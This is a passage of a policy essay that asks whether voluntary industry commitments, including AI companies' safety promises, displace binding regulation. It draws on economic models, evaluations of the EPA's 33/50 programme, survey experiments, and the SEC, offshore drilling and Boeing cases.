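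Even so, the public may not be worse off with 3 audits, because passing and enforcing a law takes time and money. Officials have to gather evidence and persuade legislators, and Fleckinger and Glachant also count the other useful policies that officials could have pursued in the meantime. If the public loses as much from all this, on average, as 2 audits are worth, the bill offers a net gain of 3 audits, the same as the promise. If the public loses more, it is better off with the promise. The promise is also certain, and if the first few audits catch most of the problems, a guaranteed 5 would be worth more than an even chance of 10 or none.

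Economists' claims that an agreement "improves welfare" need careful reading, though, because welfare usually includes the company's savings. Suppose each audit is worth $2.5 million to the public and legislating costs nothing. A promise of 4 audits has a net benefit of $6 million, compared with an expected $5 million from the bill, so the regulator in the model would accept it. But the people whom the audits protect receive $10 million of protection instead of an expected $12.5 million. The company's $3.5 million gain exceeds their $2.5 million loss, so total welfare rises, but the company doesn't compensate them.

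### Promises that prevent a campaign

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a regulator bargains on the public's behalf. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 1998 working paper that the Journal of Law and Economics published in 2000, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett instead modeled a public that has to fight for its own interests. The players are a group of identical companies and a larger group of identical consumers, who buy the companies' product but dislike the pollution.

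The game has three stages. The companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise, which costs each of them a fixed amount, f. If they do, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies make and sell their product. The total cut in pollution is Z = ZV + ZM, where ZV is the voluntary part and ZM is what the law adds.

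Maxwell and colleagues assume that abatement costs the same whether it is voluntary or compulsory, so companies cannot gain from flexibility as they do in the worked example. The gain comes entirely from avoiding a political fight. To prevent one, the companies choose the smallest ZV at which

consumers' welfare if they stay out = their welfare if they lobby − f

Suppose that consumers value each unit of oversight at 1. If companies have promised nothing, a campaign would win consumers 10 units but cost them 7 in organising and lobbying, for a net gain of 3. Now suppose the companies promise 4 units before the campaign starts. With less left to win, consumers would spend less on lobbying, while the companies would resist harder because each further unit costs them more. If a campaign would now bring total oversight to 10.5 units and cost 6.5, the net gain would be 4. Consumers already get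 4 from the promise without campaigning, so they don't organise.

Oversight has fallen from 10 units to 4, yet consumers are better off by 1 because they have not paid for a campaign. The companies are better off too. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever companies choose to head off a campaign this way, provided that one side's lobbying does not much change how well the other side's works. Without that condition, a promise could weaken consumers' position so much that they would have been better off campaigning against companies that had promised nothing.

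The proof compares the promise with the outcome of a political fight that already favours the companies. Each consumer hopes that others will pay for the lobbying, and this problem is worse for consumers because they are the larger group. The law is therefore weaker than the best one for society, and a promise that leaves both sides better off than the fight would may cut pollution even less.

As organising becomes more expensive for consumers, the companies can promise less, and beyond a certain cost they need not promise anything because consumers won't organise anyway. The companies may also promise nothing when organising is very cheap, because satisfying consumers in advance could cost more than fighting them. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues warn that government funding for consumer advocates can backfire.

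Companies also free ride on one another, since each would like its rivals to make the promises that keep the law away. They can keep a small joint promise despite this temptation if each knows that the campaign will start unless it does its share, but a large one requires them to coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting an industry agree on joint standards without fear of antitrust prosecution. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Neither model includes a race to release a product first, but later models of AI development do.

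### When a promise changes the odds

In the models so far, a promise either stops the law or fails to. In practice, it may only make the law less likely. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model of this, the company cuts pollution by an amount r before negotiating with the regulator. If they don't reach an agreement, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and pushing harder raises p but costs more.

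The regulator raises p, the chance of a law, until the cost of raising it a little further equals the benefit, which is the difference between society's welfare with the law and without it. The more the company has already done, the smaller that difference is, so the regulator makes less effort and p falls. Formally, displacement is p(0) − p(r), where p(r) is the value of p after the company has done r.

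In the audit example, suppose that the promise of 3 audits lowers the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 40%, rather than to zero. The public gets 10 audits if the bill passes and 3 if it fails, so it can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 audits, which is more than the 5 it could expect without the promise. Expected oversight falls below 5 only if the promise pushes the bill's chance below about 29%. Critics who show only that a promise made a law less likely have therefore not shown that it reduced expected oversight.

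In this model, the effect of a company's early action on social welfare depends on whether the regulator negotiates. If the regulator can only seek a law, early action always raises welfare. The regulator could still push as hard as before, and it eases off only because the law has become less valuable. If the regulator does negotiate, any early action the company chooses to take lowers welfare, because it weakens the regulator's threat and so leads to a weaker agreement. The company acts early only against a tough negotiator, since it can already get good terms from a soft one.

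These results depend on the model's details. When Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator influence how strict the law is instead of how likely it is, early action no longer affected welfare. They also note that an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the regulator tries to legislate first and later pays the company a subsidy, reached the opposite conclusion about self-regulation combined with agreements. The main results held, however, when companies could lobby against the law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* also treats the threat as the outcome of a contest between green and polluter lobbies, and still finds that an agreement emerges and improves welfare.

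### Assumptions open to doubt

The models assume that everyone can see what the company does. Maxwell and colleagues also assume that promises are binding, as when a company builds a cleaner process into its plant or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. An AI company can reassign its safety staff much more easily than it could undo either of these, and outsiders may not notice. If it promises 7 audits' worth of oversight, delivers 4 and avoids legislation, the public gets less than the 5 it could have expected, without knowing it. A promise to admit an independent auditor could therefore be worth more than the audit itself, because it lets the public check the company's other promises.

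The company must also believe that the legislature might pass the bill and that it would drop the bill in return for a promise. If the bill still has a 20% chance of passing after the company makes its promise, and would replace the promise with the full $15 million obligation, the most the company would promise at p = 0.5 falls from 7.5 audits to about 5.6. If an election cuts the bill's chance to 10% after the company has promised 7 audits, the company would now promise no more than 1.5, and unless the promise is binding it has a reason to abandon the rest.

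Whether a law would work as written is just as uncertain. If weak enforcement meant that companies carried out and paid for only 6 of the 10 required audits, a bill with an even chance of passing would be worth 3 audits to the public. The public would then lose nothing from the promise of 3. The company's maximum would also fall, to 4.5, so poor enforcement of existing laws can weaken the promises companies make to avoid new ones.

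Finally, the regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model knows how much harm each unit of abatement prevents. Nobody can say with any confidence how much one more audit would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the minimum commitment the public should accept. The company often knows more than the regulator and can make a modest promise look generous.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, ignorance of this kind makes organising harder, because people must first learn how the problem affects them. The companies can then get away with promising less. A promise to publish test results should have the opposite effect, because outsiders can more easily discover what is wrong and campaign about it. Maxwell and colleagues made the same argument about the Toxics Release Inventory, and they were among the first to look for the effect in the data.

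## From 1999 to 2019: tests of whether promises work and whether they head off laws

Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a rough measure of the public's ability to demand a law. As they expected, companies reduced toxic releases more where membership was higher. Companies therefore seem to respond to the threat of a law. But a company can cut pollution without promising anything, so the result doesn't show what a promise adds. To find out, economists compared companies that joined a federal programme called 33/50 with companies that declined. Other researchers later tested the second part of the critics' claim by asking whether people who hear about a promise become less supportive of a law.

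### How 33/50 worked

From 1989 the public could read the figures that factories had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named large polluters, some of which immediately went to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and pledged to improve. In 1991 the EPA began asking for such pledges through its 33/50 programme, which covered 17 chemicals, among them benzene, lead and mercury. The programme was named after its two national targets, a 33% cut in releases by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. The EPA measured both cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began.

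EPA (1991) announced that by July 1991 more than 200 companies had committed to cuts averaging 50%. The agency first invited the 509 companies that released the most, and by 1995 it had invited 10,167. Only 1,294 accepted, but they accounted for 58.8% of releases in 1990 (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*).

Members had to file a plan but could set their own goals, according to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*. More than 82% named a specific target. Nobody could enforce these commitments, and a company faced no penalty for dropping out, as Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*. In return, members got some technical advice, a mention in the EPA's annual reports and a certificate. The publicity was limited, since Innes and Sam found that even a researcher could obtain the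 list of members "only with effort".

Like AI companies, these companies wrote their own promises, and no court would enforce them. The difference is that the law already required every factory to report its releases, so outsiders could see whether a company had kept its promises.

Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The EPA's final record, *33/50 Program* (1999), has a section headed "Program Goals Met and Exceeded".

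### How much of the reduction came from the promises

The 1988 baseline made the programme look more effective than it was. For example, a factory that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 tonnes when it joined in 1991, and 50 tonnes in 1995 would have met the 50% target, even though it made 30 of the 50 tonnes of cuts before it joined.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found the same pattern nationally. Its 1994 report *Toxic Substances* says that two-fifths of the reduction up to that point came before the programme existed, and that companies outside it made 26% of the reduction. Cuts that members made after joining therefore made up 34% to 60% of the total, depending on how far those two shares overlap. Some of these cuts may have existed only on paper. GAO's *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* says that the EPA couldn't tell whether a company reported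 less waste because it had improved its processes, made fewer goods or changed how it estimated waste.

Members had other reasons to cut releases. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86% during the programme, compared with 40% for the other 15. Congress had also classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies could expect binding limits on them within about a decade. And the inventory had embarrassed some companies into cutting releases before the EPA wrote to them.

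In the first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry. They corrected for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and found that membership reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Membership also lowered companies' current return on investment, although their expected long-run profitability rose.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups and came to the opposite conclusion. They agreed that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. According to Bi and Khanna, the effect that Khanna and Damon found disappears after accounting for cuts made before the programme and for changes that affected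 every company in a given year.

Innes and Sam also allowed for those yearly changes but found a larger effect than anyone before them. They followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. Members were much bigger than non-members, averaging about 34,000 employees against 5,000, and released nearly eight times as much of the target chemicals, weighted by toxicity. To correct for such differences, Innes and Sam estimated how likely each company was to join, given its size, its record with inspectors and other traits. They concluded that membership cut releases by more than 45% of what members had emitted in 1990, whereas Khanna and Damon's estimate was below 19%.

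Innes and Sam also checked whether companies joined to take credit for cuts they had already made. In their sample, members had reduced releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, while non-members had reduced theirs by 35.5%. So the baseline inflated the national total, but it doesn't seem to explain why these companies joined.

The speed of the effect is harder to interpret. Between 70% and 85% of it came in 1992, the programme's first full year. Companies may have found easy savings as soon as they drew up a plan, or they may have signed up just before making changes they had already scheduled. Adjusting for a company's size and inspection record would not fully distinguish these explanations, because the data don't show which changes were already scheduled.

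The uncorrected figures show how much depends on which companies an evaluator compares.

| Companies compared | Members' reduction | Non-members' reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All reporting companies, 1990–96 (EPA figures in Innes and Sam) | 59.3% | 42.9% |
| All companies in the EPA's records, 1991–95 (Vidovic and Khanna) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies, 1991–95 (Vidovic and Khanna) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
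| Average company in the study by Innes and Sam, 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% |

Among publicly traded companies, members did no better than non-members, but when private companies are included, members did better by eleven points. Perhaps private companies gained more from joining, or perhaps the ones that stayed out were unusually slow to clean up. Innes and Sam's sample also consisted of companies with published accounts, but their figure weights small and large companies equally, whereas Vidovic and Khanna's describes each group as a whole. The gap of 16.5 points in Innes and Sam's raw figures is also much smaller than their final estimate, so that estimate depends heavily on their statistical model.

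A company counted as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so later researchers looked at individual plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Only 126 had made their own commitments, and those plants did not cut releases significantly more than the others. But a parent company could keep its promise by cutting releases at any of its plants, including those that had promised nothing. The result casts doubt on whether the plants' own promises reduced releases, but it does not settle whether the companies' promises did.

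Bi and Khanna compared committed plants with all the others, including those of companies that had never joined. Across 12,463 plants, they found that releases fell at a 35% faster annual rate at the committed ones, and that ozone-depleting chemicals did not account for the whole difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from plants that joined in 1991. Those that joined later did not cut releases significantly more than plants that never joined, perhaps because they were free riding on the programme's reputation. The final version of the study, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also found faster cuts among participants.

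Estimates of the promises' effect therefore range from no reduction to a cut of nearly half in members' emissions. Most of the evidence fits a moderate effect, concentrated among the companies that joined early. But these comparisons may all miss part of the effect. If companies feared that a failed programme would lead to compulsory limits for everyone, non-members had the same reason to cut emissions as members, and comparing the two groups would miss the cuts that both made for that reason.

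### Weak goals and the role of inspectors

Reviews that looked beyond 33/50 mostly found disappointing results. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports on work by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, who pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. They counted only measured changes, such as less pollution or less time in breach of the law, and concluded that voluntary programmes had fallen short of expectations. Darnall said that some companies took credit for joining without really adhering to the goals. She also blamed the goals, because a company that meets a programme's weak target can still do worse than a non-member that sets itself a harder one.

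Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, summarised a set of case studies that included the 33/50 programme. The reviewers thought voluntary efforts could play an important role, but they found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. This made it hard for them to recommend such programmes to a government that wants a major change in behaviour.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the EPA. They measured regulatory pressure by how heavily the authorities watched a plant and its competitors. Plants were more likely to turn the commitment into better compliance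 if they were under heavy surveillance, and less likely if they had a history of breaking the rules. The second finding counts against the hope that self-regulation will reform the worst offenders.

Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to follow through on commitments made without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the economic models, in which a stronger threat generally produces a stricter promise. The models describe what a company will agree to, whereas Short and Toffel measured what it did afterwards. A plant that commits only to escape a particular penalty has got what it wanted as soon as it signs, but a plant under routine inspection has to keep satisfying the inspectors. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

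The threat of enforcement also helps explain who joined 33/50. About half of the companies in Innes and Sam's sample joined, and they estimate that companies that had faced regulatory action in 1989 or 1990 were 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Joining was also more common in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts this last pattern, but a plant-level study by Bi and Khanna, which Vidovic and Khanna cite, found the reverse.

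The pressure on companies seems to have come mainly from regulators, courts and organised opponents rather than from ordinary buyers. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies selling directly to consumers were more likely to join or cut their releases further. They did find some evidence that companies in industries facing boycotts were more likely to join. In states that made polluters pay for damage even when they had not been negligent, companies appear to have released 25% to 30% less, though the statistical support for that figure is weak.

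### Members got fewer inspections

The EPA had said that 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat companies the same whether or not they joined. Innes and Sam tested this with records from 1,257 plants. They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections at a plant by 37% and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. A second statistical model put the reduction in inspections at 26%. The study had already allowed for emissions. Cleaner plants attract fewer inspectors, but that effect would reduce inspections by only about a further 6%.

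Those inspectors were checking compliance with the Clean Air Act, not with the companies' promises. Federal and state regulators thus seem to have relaxed their supervision of legal duties for companies that had volunteered to do something else. The promises appear to have displaced inspections rather than legislation.

Innes and Sam think the bargain was good because members cut pollution and regulators saved money that they could spend on supervising other companies. The timing makes it look less favourable. Members made most of their cuts in 1992, but inspections fell from 1993 until 1995, so a company could keep receiving lighter supervision for cuts it had largely finished making.

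Short and Toffel's work suggests a further problem. If companies keep their promises because regulators watch them closely, then rewarding a promise with fewer inspections removes part of the reason for keeping it. The two studies covered different programmes, and nobody has shown that this happened in 33/50. But Innes and Sam did find that the prospect of less state oversight was among the reasons companies made a promise in the first place, which answers the critics' question about incentives in one respect.

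### Do people who hear about promises want fewer laws?

The 33/50 program is weak evidence on whether promises stop a legislature from acting, since Congress had already passed the relevant law in 1990. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied that question with experiments, testing whether real people can be satisfied with as little voluntary action as the public in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

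They surveyed three groups that can push for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. The researchers described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to respondents and measured how much they still wanted stricter government rules. The questions covered six environmental issues, according to a later paper by other researchers, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

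This kind of experiment avoids the selection effects that complicate the evaluations of 33/50, because the researchers decide what each respondent hears about the companies. If people who hear of a promise answer differently from those who don't, the promise is the likely reason.

Malhotra and colleagues found that voters, activists and officials all became less inclined to seek strict regulation when companies had taken relatively modest steps of their own. This was true of activists and officials even though they know more about the subject than voters and have more practice at spotting an empty gesture. In Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra writes that firms may be trying to show all three audiences that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. He suspects that the same thing happens outside environmental policy. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit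 breakers that halt trading when prices fall sharply, and these may keep a government from imposing taxes instead.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Malhotra and colleagues point out that this limits what companies can achieve, because one holdout weakens the protection for all the others. It also encourages free riding, which an industry with a few large members can overcome more easily than one with thousands of small ones. The industries best able to organise a common promise may therefore also be best able to weaken the demand for a law.

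Another pair of experiments points the other way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, published in 2019, examined support for laws that would require a practice some companies had already adopted, such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages. The researchers thought people might see a law as unnecessary because companies were already dealing with the problem, or might take the companies' action as a sign that the problem was serious enough to need a law. The paper reports that corporate announcements could increase support for legislation, and that the effect varied with people's politics.

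These results may be compatible, because the two teams asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what the companies had offered, whereas the later experiments asked about laws that would make every company do what some were already doing. Suppose that AI companies volunteer for three outside audits a year, while safety experts want ten. The promise might make a law requiring three audits more popular, because it shows that three are practical, and a law requiring ten less popular, because the problem seems to be under control. The result would be a law that requires only what the companies had already promised. Defenders would be right that voluntary commitments can lead to laws, and critics would be right that they can displace stricter ones.

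No experiment has tested that explanation directly. The two teams also studied different issues and asked different questions, and either difference could account for their disagreement. In 2019, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* still described Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception in a field that had generally not asked whether private action changes what voters want.

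### From a survey answer to a lost law

A drop in stated support can prevent a law only if people hear about the promise in ordinary life, believe it, and care enough to change how they vote or campaign, and if legislators then notice.

Most promises probably fail at the first step with the general public. A survey tells every respondent about the promise, but hardly anyone outside the industry can have known which companies had joined 33/50. The voters' answers therefore show what would happen if a promise became widely known. The AI companies' promises to the White House were much better known than 33/50, but a respondent who has just read a description of a company's programme still knows more about it than most voters do.

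The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because these people follow the news about their subject and a few of them can decide whether a bill goes forward. But they too were answering a questionnaire. An official considering a real bill also hears opponents of the industry explain what the promise leaves out, and may have to justify the decision to colleagues and constituents. Activists recruited through a bird conservation society may also be easier to satisfy than campaigners who distrust the industry from the start. And a legislator can lose interest in a bill for many other reasons, including lobbying and a crowded agenda, so the experiments cannot show what share of failed bills were lost because of promises.

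Lower support is not necessarily a loss to the public, because a good enough promise can be worth more than the chance of a law. To judge whether respondents made a mistake, we would need to know how much the promise would deliver, and the evaluations of 33/50 show that this is hard to establish even with years of emissions data.

None of these experiments was about AI, and rare disasters differ from pollution in ways that could change the result in either direction. A factory's releases appear in a public database every year, so people who were reassured by a promise can find out within a year or two if the company has broken it. Years without a catastrophe, such as a reactor accident, reveal much less about whether a company is keeping its promise to prevent one, so the promise can go on reassuring people whether or not anybody is keeping it.

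Partial success also helps less with AI than with pollution. If nine of ten similar factories halve their pollution, their neighbours breathe cleaner air whatever the tenth does, but if nine of ten AI developers take precautions against a catastrophe, the tenth may still cause it. People who understand this might be less willing to accept a voluntary programme that leaves any company out. They might also be too easily satisfied once every company has signed, because signing doesn't show how carefully each one will keep its commitments.

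Finally, a disaster can quickly reverse public opinion. If companies' promises had eroded support for a law, that support may come back stronger than before as people realise that the companies had assured them the disaster would not happen. For hazards that can cause such a disaster, the main harm from promises displacing a law might be the years of weak oversight before the accident rather than the permanent loss of the law.

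## From 2008 to 2020: failures in banking, offshore drilling and aircraft certification

After a disaster, investigators can demand documents and question people under oath, so they often learn from the inside how an industry's safety arrangements worked. Investigations of three American failures produced such records. In 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed while enrolled in a voluntary programme of government supervision. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, where oil companies had been free for 17 years to ignore their own industry's safety standard. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after Boeing employees had carried out some of the government's safety checks. The law required those checks, so the crashes are better evidence of the limits of law than of the effects of voluntary commitments.

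### Investment banks volunteer for supervision

In 2004 the five largest American investment banks were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Each was a group of companies under a single parent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, had authority over the groups' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that bought and sold securities. It had no authority over the parents, although losses elsewhere in a group could cause a healthy broker-dealer to fail.

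The banks had a reason to accept more supervision because the European Union planned to use its laws to restrict foreign financial groups that had no supervisor for the group as a whole. Any of the five could have met this requirement by buying a small bank, which would have put the whole group under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division from 2006 to 2009, says in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021) that they did not want the Federal Reserve as their supervisor.

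The SEC offered them an alternative, the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. A bank that joined had to document its risk controls, report its finances regularly, keep a reserve of cash and easily sold assets, and let the SEC inspect the whole group. It also had to calculate a capital ratio under the international Basel standards and warn the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10%. In return, its broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to work out how much capital it had, instead of applying the SEC's fixed percentages.

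This case of displacement is unusual because the binding alternative already existed, and the voluntary programme let the banks avoid it. Researchers usually have to guess which law a promise prevented. Even without the programme, the banks might not have come under Federal Reserve supervision, because a bank could have walled off its European business instead, an option Sirri calls very inefficient.

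### Bear Stearns passes the tests and collapses

In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Early that month it had held up to $21 billion in liquid assets, against a requirement of $5 billion, and its capital had stayed above the programme's threshold. By Friday it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday JP Morgan Chase agreed to buy it.

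The programme tested whether a bank could survive for a year without unsecured loans, and assumed that lenders would still accept good collateral. Bear Stearns' lenders refused to lend even against good collateral. The bank had seen the danger before its supervisors did, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). From November 2006 it had been arranging guaranteed credit lines and testing itself against a 60-day emergency, which is closer to how a bank run unfolds.

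The SEC's staff had noticed other problems and done little about them. They knew before Bear Stearns joined the programme that it was accumulating mortgage securities beyond its own internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and worked so closely with the traders that their independence was in doubt. The inspector general found no attempt by the staff to make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or borrowing. The SEC approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. Its staff also let the banks' internal auditors do work that the programme's rules reserved for outside auditors.

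About 13 people monitored the banks, in teams of three, and another seven inspected them. The SEC had access to five of the world's most complicated companies but only about 20 people to examine them.

The inspector general did not claim that these failings caused the collapse. The division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers. It also argued that its requirements were stricter than the international standards and that the crisis would have overwhelmed either set of rules. Banks and insurers outside the programme were also failing.

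On 26 September 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, confirmed that the programme was ending. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work." His reasons were that banks could leave whenever they liked, which made the SEC's mandate seem weaker to them, and that no statute gave the agency authority over the parent companies. By then the programme had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve supervises by law. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act stopped large groups that had taken government rescue money from escaping that supervision simply by giving up their banks.

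The audit supports Cox in one respect, because it found that the SEC's staff acted as though they had no mandate to make Bear Stearns raise capital while its ratio stayed above 10%. But after the collapse the SEC got the remaining banks to hold more liquid assets without any new legal power, so it may have had more influence than it had used. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked power and thought the SEC could have demanded more capital. Cox also had a reason to blame the statute, because the alternative was to blame his agency.

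A law would not by itself have corrected the tests. The SEC had borrowed its capital standard from commercial banking, where supervision was compulsory, and Cox acknowledged that banks throughout the country had failed to model a complete collapse of the mortgage market. The programme's voluntary status may explain why officials hesitated to act on what they saw, but not why both they and bank regulators were measuring the wrong thing.

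### Did the programme let banks borrow more?

Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every $1 of its own capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. The law professor John Coffee (2009) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC had abandoned its old capital rule and left the banks to decide how much they could safely borrow.

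The SEC did not lift a firm cap on leverage, although a popular version of this story says it did. Congress's audit agency found in GAO (2009) that the five banks had faced no explicit leverage limit before or after 2004. The old rule had a 15-to-1 limit on debt, but broker-dealers could choose a different test based on what their customers owed them, and most of the broker-dealers that held customers' accounts chose that test.

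Kwak (2012) makes a more careful case in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* Regulators deduct an amount from a broker-dealer's capital for the risk that its holdings will lose value. The SEC expected the new models to shrink these deductions by about 40% on average. For example, a broker-dealer with $10 billion before a $4 billion deduction would have $6 billion left. If the deduction fell by 40%, to $2.4 billion, it would have $7.6 billion, and its parent could move $1.6 billion into other businesses without reducing the broker-dealer's measured capital below the original $6 billion.

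It isn't clear that the banks used this freedom. SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers generally had not taken larger positions after joining. Officials at one bank said it had reduced its deductions, but that market conditions probably drove its increase in leverage. These witnesses had reputations to protect, but older figures give their accounts some support. Of the four banks whose records GAO charted, three were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. Sirri told the Senate that no broker-dealer had fallen below the programme's floor of $5 billion in capital before deductions (Sirri, 2009).

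Kwak replies that leverage rose at all the banks after 2004. He is not much reassured by the comparison with 1998, when the failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management threatened the financial system. He concludes that the rule may have contributed to higher leverage but that nobody can tell by how much, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

The SEC relaxed a binding rule on the subsidiaries in exchange for information about their parent companies that no law entitled it to, though the effect on leverage may have been small. Regulators had similarly rewarded members of the 33/50 pollution programme with fewer inspections. A voluntary programme can therefore weaken existing law when officials reward companies for joining by relaxing rules or enforcement.

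### Nineteen years to an offshore safety rule

The federal government leases the seabed beyond state waters to oil companies. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated drilling there, proposed that every operator have a safety management programme, meaning a written system for finding hazards, controlling changes to equipment and training workers. The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), responded by writing its own standard, Recommended Practice 75, which the agency accepted in place of a rule. The present regulator dates offshore safety management from the standard's publication in 1993, and says companies could choose whether to follow it until 2010 (BSEE, 2023).

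Fifteen years after its first proposal, the Minerals Management Service asked again whether to make safety management programmes compulsory. Its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* summarises the eight comments it received. One commenter wanted to keep the programmes voluntary. Three others also preferred that, but would accept a rule covering the four elements most closely connected to accidents: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and the condition of equipment. The other four wanted the agency to require the whole standard. In June 2009 the agency proposed a rule with only the four elements.

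On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaping from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. A presidential commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and to poor risk management at all three. It also blamed the government for leaving the regulator short of money and expertise, and for making it responsible for both safety and oil revenue. The Interior Department broke up the agency.

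The final rule appeared six months after the explosion and took effect on 15 November, according to BOEMRE (2010), the agency's immediate successor. It covered the API's whole standard rather than the four elements, and regulators planned to increase inspectors from 55 to 85, as World Oil (2011) reported. A 2013 revision required audits by outside firms.

The record supports the displacement claim better than the history of the toymakers' standard does, because a regulator proposed a specific requirement and then accepted a voluntary standard in its place. The agency took almost four and a half years to get from its 2006 notice to a final rule. At that pace, the 1991 proposal would have become law around the end of 1995, nearly 15 years earlier than it did. This estimate of the delay may be too long or too short, because the explosion probably hastened the final rule, and the agency might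 have dropped its 1991 proposal even if the API had written nothing.

In 1993, the year the API published its standard, Britain by contrast began requiring offshore operators to submit a detailed safety case to a regulator. This shows that a binding regime was practical at the time, but not that the API's standard was the reason the United States lacked one. The 1988 explosion on Britain's Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people, while American regulators had no recent disaster of that size to help them overcome opposition to a rule.

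Defenders of voluntary standards can point out that the regulator had started work on the rule long before the spill. BOEMRE's *SEMS Fact Sheet* confirms this and describes the rule as making the API's previously voluntary practices mandatory. So although the voluntary standard probably delayed regulation, it also became part of the regulation. The explosion seems mainly to have changed how much of the standard the government codified. After sixteen years of voluntary practice, the regulator had proposed requiring four of the standard's elements, but six months of public anger led it to require them all.

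Nobody can say whether an earlier rule would have prevented the explosion. BP already had a safety management system, and the crew on the rig still misread a pressure test that should have warned them. A rule enforced by a few dozen inspectors might have improved BP's paperwork without changing decisions on the rig, but it would at least have given those inspectors the right to demand changes.

The commission also wanted the industry to found a safety institute modelled on the nuclear operators' INPO. It warned that the API should not run the institute, because the API lobbies for oil companies. In 2011 the API nevertheless created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre writes standards for safety audits and accredits the firms that carry them out, but unlike INPO, it does not send its own teams to rate every operator. According to the eCFR, the government's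 online code of regulations, the federal rule, which regulators last amended in June 2026, incorporates several of the centre's documents, so an industry body still writes part of the law that inspectors apply to the industry.

### Boeing employees check the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before an American airline can fly passengers in it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every component, so it delegates some of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. According to AirInsight, they had special permission to represent the FAA and confirm that systems met its requirements.

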